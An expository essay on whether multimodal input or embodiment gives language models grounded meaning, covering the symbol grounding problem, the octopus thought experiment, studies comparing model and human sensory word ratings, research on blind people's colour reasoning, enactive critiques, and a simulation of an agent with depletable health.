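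The claim that gesture, sign and images can be put into the same sequence is testable when it means that a real network can learn from that sequence with reasonable resources. Emu3's results could have been poor, and SHuBERT's results for eyebrows were. Whether pictures give a model's words their meaning is a separate question. The useful disagreements about the design concern resources, order, timing and what the recording contains.

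The most obvious difference between words and pictures is the number of tokens they need. At 24 frames a second, Emu3's method produces 24,576 tokens for each second of video. Its context of 131,072 tokens would hold a little over five seconds, in which a person might say about 15 words. Signing is especially hard to compress, because the fingers and eyebrows take up little of the picture and move quickly. Signers may also refer back to a place they assigned to a person much earlier in the conversation. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that current translation systems can't use context from that far back, because long stretches of video take too much processing and memory.

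Text comes in the order somebody wrote it in, but an engineer has to choose an order for a picture. Reading Emu3's grid line by line puts each patch 65 tokens away from the one below it, and more than 4,000 tokens away from the same patch in the next group of four frames. If "that cup" is expressed with a sign and a pointing hand, the engineer has to decide which comes first. One order can be much harder to learn than another, as with the products of prime numbers. Parallel streams, like Moshi's or the separate streams for hands and body, avoid some of these choices.

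A sequence also loses timing unless its tokens are tied to a clock. If a gesture token comes just before a word token, we can't tell from their order whether the gesture started 0.4 or 2 seconds before the word. In Moshi's 80-millisecond steps, those gaps would be 5 and 25 steps. Live systems that interleave short slices of sound and video can preserve timing in the same way, to within the length of a slice.

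The serialisation argument starts from a file that already exists, so it is least informative about what the recording contains. Emu3.5 learned from about 63 million videos with a total length of around 790 years, or roughly 7 million hours, which is about as long as Moshi's audio. Moshi's data had the voices but no pictures, while Emu3.5's had a transcript of the speech and an average of one picture every 3.7 seconds. The developers chose pictures at changes of scene and at intervals within longer scenes, which suits a cooking video. But a nod or a raised eyebrow can easily begin and end between two pictures, and the transcript leaves out the tone of voice.

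Much of the large-scale sign language video comes from broadcasts in which interpreters translate speech under time pressure. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that this signing may follow the spoken language more closely than deaf people's own signing does. Many datasets also lack conversations between signers, so models trained on them have few examples of one signer responding to another.

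## Does language need a body and something at stake?

Some critics of text-only models think words get their meaning from contact with the world, so they see adding pictures and sound as a step towards fixing the problem. Others think no recording could fix it, because they see language as something living beings do with one another, where the outcome matters to them. Evidence about smells and colours can test the claim about contact with the world, but it is little help in deciding whether a speaker needs to have something at stake.

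### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system that only rearranges symbols according to rules could connect them to the things they stand for. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains a word with other words, so a reader who knows no Chinese could keep looking words up without learning what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed grounding some basic words in the senses and building the rest from those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

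Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

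The octopus story predicts an observable failure, but whether the octopus fails depends on which messages have passed through the cable. The two islanders may never have discussed bears, whereas the web has many accounts of people fending them off, and a model trained on it can repeat the advice. The octopus may simply have seen too little relevant text, like the models trained on text from before 1931, which could barely write Python.

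Bender and Koller also defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They concluded that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts, because it has nothing to relate those expressions to. This conclusion follows from their definition and doesn't depend on the data, so a system that gave good advice about bears would not refute it.

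Also in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues ranked five kinds of experience a system could learn from: small text collections, the whole web, the senses, acting with a body, and social life. They argued that each step teaches things about language that the earlier ones can't. Models that take in images and sound have reached the third step, and robots that follow spoken instructions have started on the fourth.

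*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is stricter and separates three kinds of grounding: contact through the senses and movement, a reliable causal chain from the world to the symbol, and taking part in a community whose members give each other reasons. On this account, whatever grounding a model has comes from the people who wrote its training text, so the model gets around Harnad's problem without solving it. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad similarly suggests that some of the coherence in a model's output comes from constraints that human language has at large scale.

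### Rating the smell of a flower

Informed people disagree about how much grounding matters even in humans, so a lack of it doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* recommends treating claims about grounding as predictions, which researchers can test by checking whether models do badly with words for the concepts where grounding should matter most.

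*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four 2023 models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from several thousand people. The questions covered the senses, such as how much one experiences "flower" by smelling; movement, such as how much one experiences it with the torso; and general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting it is. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

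For each question, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of question | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. The test is also fairly lenient, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people may give something close to the average opinion, which is usually closer to each person's opinion than two people's opinions are to each other. This is probably why GPT-4 agreed with individuals better than they agreed with each other on touch, sight and the use of the hands.

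Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second supports the grounding objection, because more text could improve the results if the first is correct.

The study also compared models trained on images (GPT-4 and Gemini) with models that were not (GPT-3.5 and PaLM). GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the qualities that people's ratings link closely to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of a quality's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 questions, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 is generally thought to be much larger than GPT-3.5, so training on images may not explain all of its improvement.

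*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to separate the effects of model size and input. The researchers added GPT-4o, which takes in sound and video as well as images. They estimate from its price that it is no larger than GPT-4. Each model rated 3,611 words on six senses, ten times per word. The table shows how closely the models' ratings followed people's. A score of 1 would mean that both ranked the words in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The last column shows the agreement between two groups of ten people.

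| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on sight and no better on hearing, so sound and video brought no visible gain. On taste and smell, for which neither had any input, the two larger models agreed with people as well as people agree with each other. People agree less about these senses, so that standard is easier to meet, but the result doesn't fit the idea that a model will do worst on the senses it lacks. Size seems to have mattered more than the kind of input.

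*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. This would be surprising if text had taught the models almost nothing about the senses.

### Colour words without sight

Studies of people born blind can test whether understanding a word requires the experience it describes. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow for a banana or red for a stop sign, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar guesses about the colours of unfamiliar objects. These results are almost the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke thought, which was that a person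 born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding what colour is.

This evidence bears on an argument that Trott sets out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. If understanding language as people do depends on sensory and motor experience, a model trained only on text cannot have that understanding. But people seem able to understand colour words without the most relevant experience, so understanding can't depend on such experience for every word.

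A blind person still has far more ways to learn what words mean than a text model does. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and other senses carry information that overlaps with sight. Blind people can also ask sighted people questions, and they can connect colour words to a large vocabulary that is already grounded, as Harnad's learner connects "zebra" to horses and stripes. The evidence from blindness therefore shows that language can extend a grounded vocabulary a long way, but not that a system can start with no grounded words.

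### What comes to mind

A rating question specifies which quality to think about. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tests what models produce without that cue, by repeating experiments in which psychologists had asked people to list whatever a word brought to mind. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

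In one study, researchers asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensations and movements, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. The 21 models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states.

The researchers then checked whether the models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored about 0.38, while two groups of people would score about 0.97 with each other. An experiment with different words and categories gave similar results, 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better, and all the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

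When the same models rated nouns on 14 named qualities, the best scored 0.76, compared with 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. The models can tell which words go with emotion or touch when asked directly, but when they choose what to mention, they don't use this knowledge as people do.

This is the best behavioural evidence for the grounding objection in recent models, because it concerns what they write unprompted. But the gap between models and people has other possible explanations. Versions of the models that had only been pretrained were somewhat closer to people, so part of the gap comes from training them to be assistants, which may encourage answers that read like dictionary entries. Models that take in images still showed a gap. People also differ from models in many ways besides having bodies.

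### Language as something people do

Contact with the world is possible without a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that concepts can also get their meaning from the situation and from regular features of the environment, such as the pull of gravity. A camera and a thermometer might therefore give a system some grounding. But many critics think a system that only observes the world, however well informed, would still not be a speaker.

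In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that claims about models' command of language depend on two false assumptions. One is that a language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model can capture. The other is that data can contain all of it. They write from the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which treats thinking as something organisms do as they deal with their surroundings. On this view, language is a way of acting that is never complete, because people keep changing it as they use it.

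They name three conditions for being a linguistic agent and find that language models meet none of them. Suppose Ana asks her neighbour Ben for a loan.

- Embodiment means that she acts with a body that has its own abilities and history. She may be tired or hungry when she asks, and Ben can see it.
- Participation means that both people steer the conversation. Ben's reply changes what she says next, and the conversation may go in a direction that neither of them planned.
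- Precariousness means that her way of life can fail and depends partly on how things turn out. She could lose her home or Ben's friendship.

A chatbot could write the same request in better prose, but it would lose nothing if Ben refused.

Birhane and McGann illustrate high-stakes language with algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use on social media to avoid automatic moderation. Users write "unalive", for example, so that a filter won't suppress a post about suicide. They invented such words because they risked losing their audience. A language model can learn "unalive" from their posts and could coin a similar word if asked, but it has no posts of its own to protect.

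### Hunger, heat and the salt

A related proposal makes more specific predictions about what a model without a body will get wrong. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interacting with the world as a robot does, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's own condition, as people do with hunger and temperature. They argue that developers have worked almost entirely on the external kind. They also consider signals from inside the body a different sort of data, because an organism has to keep them within narrow limits to stay alive.

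Kadambi and colleagues' main example is a dinner party guest who is asked "Where is the salt?" The guest knows where they are sitting and how to pick up a salt shaker, and understands the question as a request. They argue that models without a body lack all of this. But a chatbot can explain that the question is probably a request to pass the salt, so the example describes how people understand the question but doesn't identify anything a model would get wrong.

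The failures Kadambi and colleagues report are mostly failures of vision and action. A point-light display shows a human figure as a few dots at the joints, and people recognise it easily. One model, shown a slightly rotated display, said that the image "appears to be a constellation". Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.0, though small rotations could still confuse it. The researchers expect more training and better architectures to help, so these failures are weak evidence that a model needs anything like hunger.

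They argue that internal states would help models understand people better and make the models safer, and they cite simulations in which agents helped each other only when their internal needs were linked. They don't report testing a language model with and without such states. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of sensations inside the body matched people's ratings as well as people's matched each other, which is some evidence against a simple version of the idea. The shortage of emotions in the lists that Chlapanis and colleagues collected fits the idea better.

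### Present limits and permanent ones

Futrell and Mahowald reject the argument that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. They also object to what they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", the common move in these debates of treating a limit of today's language models, or of research on them, as a limit of language models in principle.

Their historical example is a small network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in the 1980s to learn English past tenses. It represented words with Wickelphones, unordered features based on sounds. In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a famous criticism, much of it about this choice. The criticism was valid, but many people mistook a flaw in that one model for a basic limit of neural networks. Later researchers stopped using Wickelphones.

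Futrell and Mahowald nevertheless concede a lot about interaction. Bunzeck and colleagues argue that language models find patterns in how people use language but don't learn by using it with anyone. Futrell and Mahowald sympathize and agree that "there is something off" about learning only from which words occur together. They also find a related argument by Culbertson and colleagues compelling. Research on how languages evolve suggests that the need to communicate stops a language from becoming very predictable and useless.

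Suppose speakers need to name eight objects, all equally often. If they use one word for everything, the next word is perfectly predictable, but a listener picks the right object only one time in eight. If they use a different word for each object, each word carries three bits of uncertainty, but the listener is always right. Pressure to be understood therefore favours eight words, even though pressure to be predictable favours one.

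Next-token prediction rewards only accurate prediction, but a model in pretraining doesn't choose the language it predicts. It is trained to match text that people wrote in order to be understood, so the text already reflects the pressure to communicate. The risk of ending up with a language that is useless for communication would be greater for models that learned from one another's output over many generations with no listener to satisfy.

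Futrell and Mahowald expect training with communicative goals to overcome these limits. Their examples are learning from human feedback, interaction between several models, tasks tied to the world, and agents that have to help a user write working code. So far, training with rewards has greatly improved models' programming, but preference training made Mistral 7B's clarifying questions less like people's. Both their expectation and the critics' claim that the limits are permanent are forecasts.

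### The model and the system around it

It also matters whether we are asking about the bare model or the system that contains it, such as ChatGPT, a distinction Murray Shanahan draws in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). The bare model only predicts what comes next, whether it is completing a sentence about the first person on the Moon, a sentence about where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed, or the first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". To a reader, these completions are a fact about history, a fact within a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme.

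A larger system can treat these cases differently, for instance by checking a historical claim against a source. It can also have a body. SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers introduced in 2022, uses a language model to estimate which of the robot's skills would help with a spoken request, and a second component to estimate which would succeed in the robot's current position. The robot then carries out the skill with the best combined score. If someone says they have spilled a drink, it can fetch a sponge. The language model is still a next-token predictor, but its output now helps determine what the robot does.

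The stakes of a conversation can also lie in the larger system that a model is part of. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's words had consequences for him and for the airline, but none for the model.

Shanahan contrasts such systems with an infant, who is born into a community and learns language by interacting with other people in a world they share. Adding a robot arm to a trained model reverses this order, because the model learns language before it interacts with the world. Experiments would have to show whether the order affects what the model can do. On the enactive account, the order matters whatever the experiments show, because a speaker's history is part of what makes them a speaker.

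### An agent that can die

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) tried to build Birhane and McGann's three conditions into software. They first turned the conditions into criteria that an engineer could check. They defined a body as a lasting state that limits what the system can do and bears the consequences of its actions. Participation requires each side's signs to change how the other behaves later. Precariousness requires the system's survival or capacity to depend partly on its behaviour.

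A chatbot that forgets every conversation meets none of these criteria. One that keeps lasting notes about its user meets the criterion for participation, and a robot that carries out tasks meets the criterion for a body. Chen and Chen find that six earlier simulations meet all three, and most of these have agents that need energy, food or health to keep going. They also count a news recommender that learns from readers' clicks as taking part in language, because they treat its choice of stories as a linguistic act. These criteria don't measure how well a system uses words.

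Their own agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent then chooses among four responses:

1. answer and appeal for protection;
2. answer and propose protection as a fair exchange;
3. refuse, but appeal for protection;
4. refuse in silence.

The wording comes from fixed text. The partner may then decide to protect the agent, which saves it about four points of damage at full health. Answering loses the agent about 1.75 points, so it is better than staying silent only if the chance of protection is above 44% (1.75 ÷ 4). The agent has to learn these chances from experience with each kind of request and each partner.

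In one population, partners tended to reward an appeal after a polite request and an exchange after a businesslike one. In another, partners tended to do the reverse, and the agents there learned the opposite habits. Agents that paid attention to the request and the partner lived about 1.5 rounds (5% to 6%) longer than agents that ignored these differences. An agent's health had a small effect on its choices. Cutting its expected remaining life from 50 rounds to one shifted about five more choices in a hundred than it did in a version that ignored health.

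To test the effect of precariousness alone, Chen and Chen took agents that had already learned these habits and restored their health after every round. In another version, they removed bodily damage and gave the agents a score to maximise. Only the mortal agents carried the benefit of a good reply into the next round. This result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had reset or frozen the other agents' health.

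The agents without lasting stakes still matched their expressions to the requests, and good choices still made partners more likely to protect them. They had formed these habits while mortal, but their method of estimating a partner's response doesn't depend on being mortal. In this experiment, having lasting stakes changed what the words did for the speaker but had little effect on which words it chose.

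Chen and Chen acknowledge that their evidence comes from a single setup with scripted partners and a simulated body. They also distinguish their criteria from a stronger standard, which requires an agent to produce and maintain itself as an organism does.

### Could any behaviour count?

Harnad's version of the grounding objection could be answered by behaviour. He proposed testing whether a robot can do everything people can do with the things their words refer to, as well as talk about them. A robot that could find a zebra, feed it and discuss it for years would pass. Text models can't take this test, but a system like SayCan is a small step towards it.

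Under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning because of how it was trained. The definition may be a good one, but someone who accepts it can't use the models' mistakes as evidence for it, since they would deny that the models had learned meaning even if the models made no mistakes.

Observers can look for signs that a system is participating in a conversation, such as asking what "the bank" refers to or reacting to a story while it is being told. Models have often done badly at both. Some of these failures come from turn-based software and some from training, and developers have started to reduce them without giving the models anything to lose.

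The precariousness condition is harder to test. If its defenders accept Chen and Chen's agent, then a program with four responses in fixed wording is a linguistic agent and a fluent chatbot is not, so the condition has little to do with skill in language. If they reject the agent because its death is only simulated, then no behaviour could show that a program meets the condition, since a program can imitate any behaviour without being alive. In both cases, how well a model writes or converses is no evidence for or against the condition.

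Having something at stake may still matter for responsibility. When Ana promises to repay Ben, he can rely on her partly because she would lose his trust if she broke her word. If a chatbot makes the same promise, Ben needs to know which person or company will have to keep it.
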